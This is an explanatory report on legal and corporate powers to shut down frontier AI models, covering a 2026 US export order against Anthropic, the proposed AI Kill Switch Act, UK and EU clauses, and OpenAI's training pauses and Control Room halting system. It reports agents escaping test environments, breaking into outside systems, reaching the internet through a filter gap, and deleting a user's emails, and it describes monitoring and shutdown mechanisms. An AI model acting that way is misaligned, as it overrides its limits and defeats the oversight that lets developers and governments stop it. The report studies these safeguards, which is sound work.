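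The public evidence supports Anthropic's account of how serious the jailbreak was, though most of it comes from Anthropic, which also chose to show Moussouris the report. Outsiders can repeat Anthropic's tests on rival models, but those tests show only that this jailbreak had produced nothing special so far. They can't rule out that a variant would unlock capabilities that only Mythos has. Officials may have feared this, but they have published nothing that would let anyone judge. The news site Semafor reported another motive, a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this when discussing the jailbreak.

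### Whether using a model is an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian technology that has military uses. The department usually does this by publishing a rule, but it can also send one company a private "is informed" letter that immediately requires it to have a licence for certain exports. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

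Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The department had never used that power before, an export control expert said in Reuters's report on the letter, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The other provision covers exports that carry an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

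The order applied to people inside the United States through the deemed-export rule. This rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as exporting it to that person's home country, unless the person is a lawful permanent resident. Many of Anthropic's researchers therefore lost access. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that those researchers could include the people best able to fix the problem.

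The order covers ordinary users only if the model is controlled technology and answering a prompt counts as releasing that technology. The second condition is weaker, because a user sees the answer but never receives the weights or the source code. The department itself advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it.

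The government's best reply probably rests on distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a large number of another model's answers. If enough answers can reveal how to build something similar, access gives away some of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unpersuasive because programmers can also, with effort, reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the deemed-export rule expressly excludes finished programs.

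Rozenshtein also suggests that an answer might itself be controlled technology if someone needed it to build or use a controlled hacking tool, which could justify blocking dangerous answers. But the letter named the models, not particular answers, so the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from the rest. It would also have to explain why a rule about hostile intelligence services justified cutting off a hospital in Canada.

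Rozenshtein, writing before the letter's text became public, thought the legal framework was at least plausible. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Both views are reasonable, because the law fits model weights fairly well but fits remote access badly. No court has settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by its law firm, Spencer Fane.

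### How the controls came off

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no developer knows how to build.

On 26 June a second letter from Lutnick let a list of approved organisations, and Anthropic's foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again. He had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place, and noted Anthropic's promise to work with the government on standards and releases. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and public access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

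By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models, computing power, and staff for joint research. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) could not establish which of these changes had persuaded officials. Another developer would therefore not know whether improving its classifier or its relationship with the commerce secretary would get such an order lifted. In a September interview reported in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), Lutnick said of Anthropic, "They've done what we asked."

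### Who decided, and by what standard

Lutnick had close to sole authority. Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, joined the calls, but Lutnick signed both the order and the later letter that relaxed it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler said "is informed" letters don't need their formal approval, S&P Global (2026) reported.

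The letter's standard was an unacceptable risk of diversion, but the department never explained how serious a jailbreak must be to meet it. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two possible tests. The government could ask whether a model gives adversaries something they can't get elsewhere, or it could act on any sufficiently dangerous ability. Anthropic's comparison with rival models is a strong defence under the first test but irrelevant under the second. An official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration, which sounds like the second test.

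The government made very little of this public. It did not release the June letter, but the press obtained copies. On 18 June, four House members from both parties wrote to ask what evidence the department had, whether it had skipped a notice process that the statute requires, and who could decide to restore access (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). In an August letter, five senators were still asking what the standards were, which officials were responsible, how a decision could be appealed, and what the criteria were for lifting restrictions (U.S. Senate, 2026).

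Anthropic could have gone to court, as it had over the supply chain designation, but the ruling in that case came six months after the designation began. Negotiation ended the export controls in 18 days. HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm, suggests that other companies consider negotiating too. That is sensible advice for a company losing customers, but if every company follows it, judges may never review such an order.

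Kessler defended the decision before the committee, saying it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that CAISI does such assessments. He did not say what the evaluation had found. He also doubted that more regulation would mean more national security, and said companies now knew the department had tools to use if they ignored the voluntary review of new models that President Trump had set up on 2 June. A better defence would have been that, if the jailbreak was as dangerous as officials believed, waiting months for a published rule would have been reckless.

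### What critics wanted instead

Rozenshtein calls the order "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts" and wants Congress to set standards and a process. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says that "is informed" letters are fairly routine but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented, and asks why the government singled out Anthropic. Some suspected the order was revenge for the Pentagon dispute. Hegseth, the defence secretary, did not sign the order but encouraged that suspicion by celebrating it. According to the article, the department could end the speculation by publishing what the threat is and what steps would remove it.

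Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, objects that a company's private report to a cabinet secretary triggered the shutdown without independent validation. His argument does not depend on the jailbreak being minor, because he thinks even good evidence needs a proper process. He proposes an independent agency that could review an urgent claim within 72 hours, order a temporary remedy and publish a written finding within 30 days. Orders would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines. A narrow jailbreak might require only a patch and monitoring.

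That would have suited the June case well, but it would be too slow for a model that was copying itself to other machines, because the review comes before the remedy. A staged rule that began with a short halt would avoid this delay.

On 10 June, two days before he received the letter, Amodei published an essay calling for compulsory third-party testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He wrote that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of models that presented unacceptable risks, according to Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) reports that the scientist Yann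 LeCun blamed Amodei's "fear mongering" for what followed. But asking for a power with safeguards is consistent with objecting to its use without them. Blocking a model before launch is also less disruptive than recalling one that hospitals and banks already use.

### How far the precedent reaches

The order shows that one official can get a frontier model withdrawn worldwide in under five hours when the developer cooperates. It went to one company, Anthropic, which controlled both models and chose to switch them off. Anthropic's other models kept running, so customers could use those instead. A society-wide shutdown could not rely on one willing company controlling every model, and it would leave customers with no other models to use.

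The government was worried about people misusing the models. Cutting off users deals with that, but the letter did not require Anthropic to stop running the models on its own machines, and its American staff could lawfully have kept using them. An order like this would do little about a model acting against its developer's instructions.

Even for cutting off users, a similar letter may work less well next time. Americans lost access to the models only because Anthropic could not check nationality quickly. HSF Kramer reports that the company has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. With that information, a developer could obey the same kind of letter and keep the model running for every American customer.

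## Proposed laws that name who may order a shutdown

In June 2026 the US commerce secretary had to use an export law to get two AI models taken offline. Lawmakers in Washington and London have proposed statutes that would name the person who may order AI systems shut down, and the European Commission already has a similar power over general-purpose models. Most of these texts give the decision to one official. They differ more on what must go wrong before that official may act and on who can reverse the order.

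### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to stop a model from answering requests, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or shut the model down. The secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the department's civilian cyber-defence body, and would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

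Neither of those two has to agree, so the secretary would have sole authority. But the president can dismiss all of these officials, and a president determined to have or avoid a halt could replace a secretary who disagreed. Consulting two other members of the same administration may leave the secretary better informed, but it is a weak check on a decision the president wants.

Before giving an order, the secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. Four kinds of event count:

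- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the model down, or interference with one;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the model of a capability, an intention or an action from a system meant to monitor it or shut it down;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or obtaining its own weights.

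Only the second kind requires that someone has been harmed, so the secretary could act before a disaster. The fourth is broad enough that it might have covered the agent that kept deleting a Meta safety director's emails, if the underlying model was expensive enough to qualify.

The action must be proportionate to the incident's "nature and immediacy", which should prevent an extreme response to a small incident. This requirement does not cover the harm that the order itself might do. The secretary must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the general rules on shutdown capability, months or years before any order is issued, but the clause on emergency orders does not repeat that duty.

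A company that receives an order has 48 hours to ask the secretary who issued it to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The secretary then has five days to reply, and the petition fails if no reply comes. A company that used its full 48 hours could therefore wait a week for a decision with its model off.

The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue. The bill sets no deadline for the judges and no standard for them to apply. They can suspend the order while they consider the case, because the general law on agency decisions allows it and the bill does not prevent it. The bill gives these rights only to the company. A hospital that relied on the model would be notified, where practicable, that the order might affect it.

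This proposal would be much better if the secretary's silence ended a contested order instead of confirming it. The order would then lapse within a week unless somebody was willing to defend it. Under Rasser's proposal, an agency's order would likewise lapse if the agency missed its own deadlines.

The secretary must also report to Congress on the finding, the measures ordered and the company concerned, but the bill sets no deadline. In August, senators were still asking for the standards behind the June order against Anthropic. The bill would give them a right to an explanation, but without a deadline they might wait as long to receive it.

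### Hard cases for the American bill

In the earlier example, a model running on rented servers in three countries starts jobs that nobody asked for, and its logs disagree with its traffic. The secretary could act if the model is doing this by itself, because it would be pursuing an unintended goal and perhaps hiding the fact, but if the logging software is faulty, no covered incident has occurred. The bill requires the secretary to determine which it is when nobody yet knows, and does not specify how sure the secretary must be. If only one alarm in twenty is real, a secretary who acts on every alarm would make a false determination 19 times out of 20, even if acting was the sensible choice.

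The sponsors describe a more preventive power than the bill's text provides. Congressman Ted Lieu's press release for the bill, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), describes a power to slow or stop an AI system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text does not cover a system that can cause harm but has not yet misbehaved.

The bill also excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". If a developer's testers found that a new model sabotaged attempts to shut it down in a third of their trials, the secretary would have to wait until the model did the same thing with customers. There is a decent reason for the exclusion, since testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose, and a company that could lose its product over a test result would have a reason to test less. But tests are also where a developer is most likely to see a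 dangerous tendency while there is still time to deal with it.

It is less clear whether an escape from a test counts. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all admitted that agents got out of test environments and broke into other companies' systems. Such a break-in would probably count, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which an escaped agent has left. However, the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a company could argue that its test was still running.

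The jailbreak behind the June order would probably not have qualified as a covered incident under the bill. Amazon's researchers found it by testing, nobody had died, and the model was doing what its user asked. The bill mainly addresses models that act against their makers' intentions, not people who misuse them. It also leaves the export-control power in place, so an official who couldn't show a covered incident could still send another letter like Lutnick's.

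Each order goes to "the covered entity at issue", which is a serious obstacle to a society-wide shutdown. If one developer's model began copying itself and three rivals had trained theirs in much the same way, the secretary could stop the first company but would need a separate incident at each of the others before ordering them to stop. The secretary could ask the rivals to stop, and they might well agree, but the bill would not require them to.

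A company is a covered entity only if it operates the model or a product that contains it, offers it to others through an online service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The computing used to develop the model must also have cost more than $100 million at market prices. This definition would exclude a developer launching its first product, because it would have no revenue from the year before. It may also exclude a developer that only publishes its model's weights for download, since that may not count as offering the model through anything like an online service.

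A model that a developer uses only inside the company reaches no outsiders and earns nothing directly, so it may not meet the conditions for coverage on its own. If the company is covered because of its public model, its lawyers would still have a good argument that this doesn't extend to everything it runs, because the conditions all refer to "such technology". Developers use new models internally before they release them, so the secretary might be unable to shut down the model that most needed stopping. It is also doubtful that the secretary could stop training, because the listed measures all concern running or using a model. The list is not exhaustive, but an unfinished model may not yet be a system that anyone has "developed".

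The secretary could close some of these gaps. Within 90 days of enactment, and every year after that, the secretary must update the definitions of the companies and models covered. An update could bring in internal models. The secretary would therefore help decide which companies have to obey the secretary's own orders. The secretary could not change the definition of an incident, however, so only Congress could let the secretary act on a test result or a forecast.

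### Britain's last-resort clause

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates the rules for companies that run essential services and the computer networks behind them. While the bill was in the House of Commons, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), with eleven co-sponsors from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru and one independent. It would have let ministers write regulations giving a Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of data centres or of the AI systems they run. The amendment would not have allowed anyone to order a shutdown until those regulations were written.

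The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system caused or contributed to a security or operational compromise of an important network, and that the compromise poses a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The clause also covers criminals or foreign agents who use an AI system to attack a network, because the system need not have acted by itself.

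This test works better than the American one when the facts are uncertain, because the minister needs only reasonable grounds and the catastrophe need not have happened yet. But a break-in or breakdown must already have happened, or the minister must have grounds to think so. ITPro reported that Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat who took up the proposal in the House of Lords, called it a "vital safety net" for halting a runaway system before it can compromise national infrastructure. However, his clause would normally apply only after a system had compromised at least one network, though it could prevent the damage from spreading.

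The clause is also closer to a society-wide power, because the minister could direct many data centres to stop without showing an incident at each one. The minister would not have to consult anyone. Formally, "the Secretary of State" in a British statute means any minister of that rank, so any of them could give the direction alone, although in practice the minister responsible for the subject would do it.

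The Lords version, by Clement-Jones, Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding, is among the August 2026 amendments to the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Sobel's definition covered only AI systems available to many people in Britain or to essential services. The Lords version also covers emergencies caused by any AI system operating from data centres, including the internal model that the American bill may miss, and would let the minister close the data centre in response.

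Under both versions, Parliament receives a report with the reasons for a direction within seven days of it, and the minister must take reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. Neither version requires a vote, unlike the Civil Contingencies Act. Under the last-resort clause, the data centres would stay off even if Parliament condemned the shutdown in debate.

The High Court has a limited role. Both versions impose duties to prepare, such as installing shutdown equipment, keeping a secure channel to the minister and rehearsing. If a company seemed to be neglecting those duties, the regulations could let the minister, or someone the minister designates, close its premises or turn off its systems. The company could then apply to the High Court, which could confirm, vary or cancel the requirements and order compensation. A company that obeyed the original direction would have only ordinary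 judicial review, in which judges mostly ask whether a minister acted lawfully and reasonably, not whether the decision was the best one.

The Lords text also contains a drafting error. It adds a new subsection on penalties but keeps Sobel's old cross-references, so the duty to tell a company about the High Court now refers to the subsection on prison terms. A court could probably work out the intended meaning, and the sponsors could easily correct the error, but a company's lawyers would look for this kind of mistake in an emergency.

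The duty to keep a secure channel and hold exercises may be the most useful part. The channel would give a British minister the contact list that the American emergency statutes don't provide, and the exercises would show in advance which operators could not carry out an order.

Clement-Jones separately proposed giving a halting power to a regulator, the AI Security Institute, which is the government's testing body. It could require a company to suspend or restrict a frontier system that failed the institute's safety standards, if the system's capabilities posed a material risk to the networks behind essential services. A bad test result could be enough, even without an incident. The institute's staff are better qualified than a minister to judge such a result, but they would also set the standards, inspect the companies and decide who had failed. Later regulations would cover notice and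 appeals.

### What the British government proposed instead

The Commons passed the bill on 16 June 2026 without Sobel's clause. In early September, ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). A week later, the Cabinet Office rejected the kill switch, saying that the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). According to the BBC, the Cabinet Office's main argument was that the same models would remain available abroad (quoted in Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*).

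But the government was already asking Parliament for its power over risky suppliers' products, and that power has a lower threshold. Clauses in the *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) would let a minister order a company that provides or supplies an essential service to stop using a product if the minister considers that a risk to national security "arises or could arise" from it. The order must be necessary and proportionate, but nobody would have to show a breach or a likely catastrophe.

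These clauses require more procedure than the last-resort clause. Both Houses must first approve regulations naming the kinds of company that can receive an order. In urgent cases the regulations can take effect immediately but lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approve them, though orders already given under them remain valid. The minister must consult the customer and the supplier where practicable, publish a notice of each order with a summary of the reasons, and tell Parliament each year how many orders there were. The minister can skip the consultation and leave matters out of the notice for national security reasons. Since every order under these clauses concerns national security, those exceptions could easily become routine.

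On 19 October the government added an amendment specifically on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says it is meant to find out how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with consultation and detailed regulations to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require testing, with sanctions for those that refuse. Those powers could help a minister learn that a model was dangerous, but inspecting a model is different from ordering it to stop.

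### The European Commission's power to request a recall

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict the availability of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it. These models can do many kinds of task, and they include the ones behind chatbots. The Commission's enforcement powers over them began on 2 August 2026. The amendments to the Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned postponing the rules for high-risk systems, not this power.

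The Commission's 27 members decide by majority, so 14 votes are enough. They can empower one member to take more routine measures. Officials in the Commission's AI Office would do the preparatory work and may, but need not, begin with a "structured dialogue" with the company.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission make three kinds of request to the provider of a model. It can ask the provider to comply with its duties under the Act. It can ask the provider to reduce a risk, if an evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk across the Union. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This last request is the most drastic, yet it has the loosest condition, because it need only be necessary and appropriate. A court would probably still insist on strong evidence, because EU law requires the Commission's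 measures to be proportionate.

A request depends on the provider to carry it out, and a separate article lets the Commission fine a provider that fails to comply. Before imposing the fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply. If the provider offers commitments during the dialogue, the Commission can instead make them binding by decision. A provider willing to risk the fine could therefore keep its model running for weeks or months. It could also go to the EU's courts, but the Commission's measure would stay in force unless the judges suspended it.

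National authorities have a stronger power over products built on these models. If a product breaks the Act and presents a risk, they can require the company responsible to fix, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days, and can restrict it themselves if the company does nothing. Neither this power nor the Commission's is designed to work overnight. The Commission's power also applies only to models on the European market, so it mostly wouldn't cover a model that a developer was still training or using only for its own research.

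### A vetoed Californian bill, and a pause ordered by Congress

California nearly enacted a shutdown law in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have applied to very large models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, developers would have had to set up a way to carry out a "full shutdown" and write down the conditions in which they would use it. The shutdown would have covered training, which the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't mention, but only those copies of the model that the developer controlled.

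The developer would have decided when to act. If a developer broke its duties, the state's attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction. Requiring a judge to agree before an order takes effect is a form of shared authority. Judges can grant temporary orders within days, or hours in an extreme case, so this process would suit a slowly developing danger better than a model that was already spreading.

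Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that a law based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. His objection also applies to the AI Kill Switch Act, which uses the same $100 million figure, although the secretary could change the definition in annual updates. SB 53, the narrower law that California enacted in 2025, contains no shutdown requirement.

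A legislature can also order a halt itself. Frazier and co-author Lisa Klaassen cite a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI. Congress would have judged the danger in advance, so no official would have to make a finding about an incident.

A statute applies to every developer at once, and no court could object that the president had acted without Congress. The members who voted for it would also have to answer for the cost. But passing a law requires both chambers and usually the president's signature, which is far too slow for an emergency. Congress would also have to write a definition of advanced AI that still applied after months of new products. And a pause in development would leave existing models running, so the government would still need someone with the authority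 to stop a dangerous one.

### Objections and the sponsors' replies

The AI Kill Switch Act names one official to decide on a shutdown and two people to consult, so Frazier and Klaassen's complaint that kill-switch proposals are unclear is a little unfair to the bill on that point. The complaint is fairer about what must be shut down, because an order to "shut down such technology" doesn't specify whether other companies' products built on the model must stop too.

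Their point about when a halt is justified is the hardest to answer. The American bill gives no standard of proof, and the British clause gives two vague ones whose probabilities have to be multiplied. Suppose one minister thinks that a 30% chance that AI caused a breach is reasonable grounds, and that a 10% chance of the breach leading to catastrophe is a reasonable likelihood. That minister could order a shutdown on a 3% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI. Another minister, who took both phrases to mean an even chance, would wait for 25%. Both readings are defensible, so under the same clause one minister could order a shutdown fairly readily and another only very reluctantly. Guidance with worked examples, published in advance, would narrow the range without putting a number in the statute.

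The Washington Examiner opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI that has disabled air traffic control across the United States and changed the passwords on its own servers to lock out its controllers. The developer could not carry out a shutdown order in that situation, which is a good reason to test the shutdown mechanism beforehand and to have a second way to cut off the servers. The article's larger claim, that a kill switch would cause the disaster, is harder to accept in general. A shutdown mechanism does give intruders a target, and stopping a model that ran air traffic control could be dangerous, but developers already need some way to switch off their models, whether or not the government may order them to use it.

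Others worry that governments would use the power for their own ends. Smith questions the democratic scrutiny of Britain's October amendment, which the government introduced so late that Parliament had perhaps one day to examine it. She also cites research finding that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Those figures suggest that regulation can hold back releases even when nobody invokes it, though they concern ordinary rules and not shutdown powers. The worry about governments' motives has a concrete basis in the United States, because the June order came from an administration already in a dispute with the company.

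The sponsors reply partly that the power is needed. Lieu argues that AI systems "can go rogue", as quoted in the Washington Examiner, and Clement-Jones presents his clause as a last resort. The better reply is that the AI Kill Switch Act would require an official to identify an incident, choose a proportionate measure, explain it to Congress and face a court, which is much more than Lutnick had to do. But these safeguards would restrain only officials who used the new law. An administration that wanted to punish a company could still use its export powers, so a bill meant to prevent abuse would also need to limit the older powers.

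Some companies that would have to obey a shutdown order support the power to issue one. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud provider Civo, told ITPro that letting ministers switch off data centres was a necessary safeguard but solved only half the problem, because foreign suppliers and governments can already cut Britain off. Civo sells a British alternative to those suppliers, so he has an interest in making that argument. But the June order did cut off British users of the two Claude models without any British minister's involvement.

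### How the texts compare and where they stand

Only the European power in this table is in force. The two bills in Congress will lapse in January 2027 unless they pass before then. In Britain, a major vote on the cyber bill was due on 24 November, according to *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026). The government could support the bill in that vote and still oppose the last-resort clause.

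| Text | Who decides | Required finding | Whom it reaches | Court and legislature | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary, consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | A covered incident has occurred | One company at a time | Appeals court on request; report to Congress with no deadline | Introduced in the House in July 2026 |
| Sobel's clause | A Secretary of State, once regulations exist | Reasonable grounds to believe AI compromised a network and the risk is catastrophic | Data centres and widely used AI systems | High Court for enforcement action; report to Parliament within seven days | Commons passed the bill without it in June 2026 |
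| Lords last-resort clause | As in Sobel's clause | As in Sobel's clause, but including AI used only internally | Data centres and large AI providers | As in Sobel's clause | Government rejected the idea in September 2026 |
| AI Security Institute clause | The institute | A system fails safety standards and poses a material risk | Providers and operators of frontier systems | Appeals left to regulations; no report on each order | Proposed in August 2026 |
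| British supplier orders | A Secretary of State or the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a Cabinet Office minister | A national security risk arises or could arise | Customers that provide or supply essential services | Judicial review; yearly report to Parliament | Government amendment |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | A recall is necessary and appropriate | Providers of general-purpose models | EU courts; no report on each request | In force since August 2026 |
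| SB 1047 | The developer, or a court at the attorney general's request | For a court order, a breach of the developer's duties | Developers of very large models | A court decides before any compulsory halt | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Congress | None | Developers of advanced AI | Courts could hear challenges to the law | Introduced in 2026 |

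## Developers that stop their own systems

A developer can stop its own model without a new statute. It holds the weights, keeps the logs of the model's activity, and runs the software that starts and ends each job. Nobody outside the company has all three. In September 2026 an OpenAI agent got out of a training environment, and the company's monitoring raised an alert 12 minutes after the agent first reached the internet, sooner than any regulator could have noticed. Staff took another two and a half hours to stop the run.

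### Who decides inside a company

Most leading developers have published a policy on when they would hold back a dangerous model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research group that tests AI models, lists commitments to halt development among the features these policies tend to share. The policies are usually clearer about the conditions for a halt than about who would order one outside working hours.

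Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group makes recommendations, company leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. This is close to sole authority with a duty to consult. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy require both the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer to judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. Under the February 2025 revision of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, plans for dealing with a dangerous capability go to internal councils for approval.

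These procedures suit planned decisions, such as whether to release a model next month. For emergencies, OpenAI has delegated the decision to much lower levels of the company. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated detectors that monitor a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

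Under this rule, a training run stops when nobody can tell whether an alarm is real. Most of these halts will probably be unnecessary, but they lose fairly little progress because developers save copies of a model during training and can resume from the latest one. The rule doesn't specify whether one engineer may stop the run if the others on call disagree.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI first stopped work in July 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It halted research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools able to reach the internet, then decided separately for each kind of work whether it could restart.

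On 18 August OpenAI announced a longer pause, having stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning a model attempts tasks, often with tools that could do damage outside the test, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The company spent the two weeks attacking its own research systems to find weaknesses and extending its monitoring to more of those systems. It also slowed down because of early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be capable of critical cyberattacks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks, while smaller runs tested the safeguards. The announcement is signed "OpenAI" and does not name who made the decision.

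The new arrangements failed within five weeks. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the internet address filter and used it to question an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that a staff member acknowledged the alert three minutes after it fired. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. The August rule gave them half an hour if this was a highest-priority alert.

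OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the two conditions for resuming that the company set on 25 September: confirming that it had closed the gap and carrying out further simulated attacks on the system. The affected run would never resume. OpenAI planned to start a new one with more alignment training, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reported that customers noticed nothing because ChatGPT and the paid service for programmers kept running.

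The pause ended on 1 October. Three days earlier, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. The company said it was still working towards a full safety case, meaning a structured argument from evidence. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes offline training environments that its strongest models had tried to break out of. These are sensible precautions, but OpenAI both wrote the conditions for restarting and judged whether it had met them.

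### Stopping a job within 35 seconds

In November OpenAI announced a system meant to prevent another delay like September's. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes central software that tracks every job running a model on the company's research computers and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the steps. A monitor, itself an AI model, reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, it either alerts staff or pauses the training job directly by sending the job's ID to Control Room. When the job next requests computing time to produce more output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it doesn't. The 35-second delay occurs because that software keeps a short-lived copy of the permissions, which can be slightly out of date.

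If Control Room fails, is disabled or is tampered with, the software refuses every request until Control Room is working again. An intruder therefore can't keep a model running by attacking Control Room, but could stop much of OpenAI's research that way. The company has accepted the risk of a large false halt to reduce the risk of a missed emergency. That risk is easier to accept for research than for a service that hospitals use, and OpenAI has separate ways to withdraw its public products.

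The 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitor decides to stop the job. In September the delay came after a quick alert, so the faster switch helps most if the monitor can use it without waiting for people. By 18 November OpenAI had arranged for training jobs to stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). An automatic stop was supposed to work in September too, so testing this one regularly matters more than how many seconds it takes.

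### Whether to leave the decision to developers

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a shutdown mechanism but let companies decide when to use it. Senator Rand Paul blocked the bill in September 2026. The case for Kennedy's approach is that developers understand their models best and can act in minutes, whereas an official would first have to find out what was happening. An engineer can also pause a training run without first making a finding that would hold up in court.

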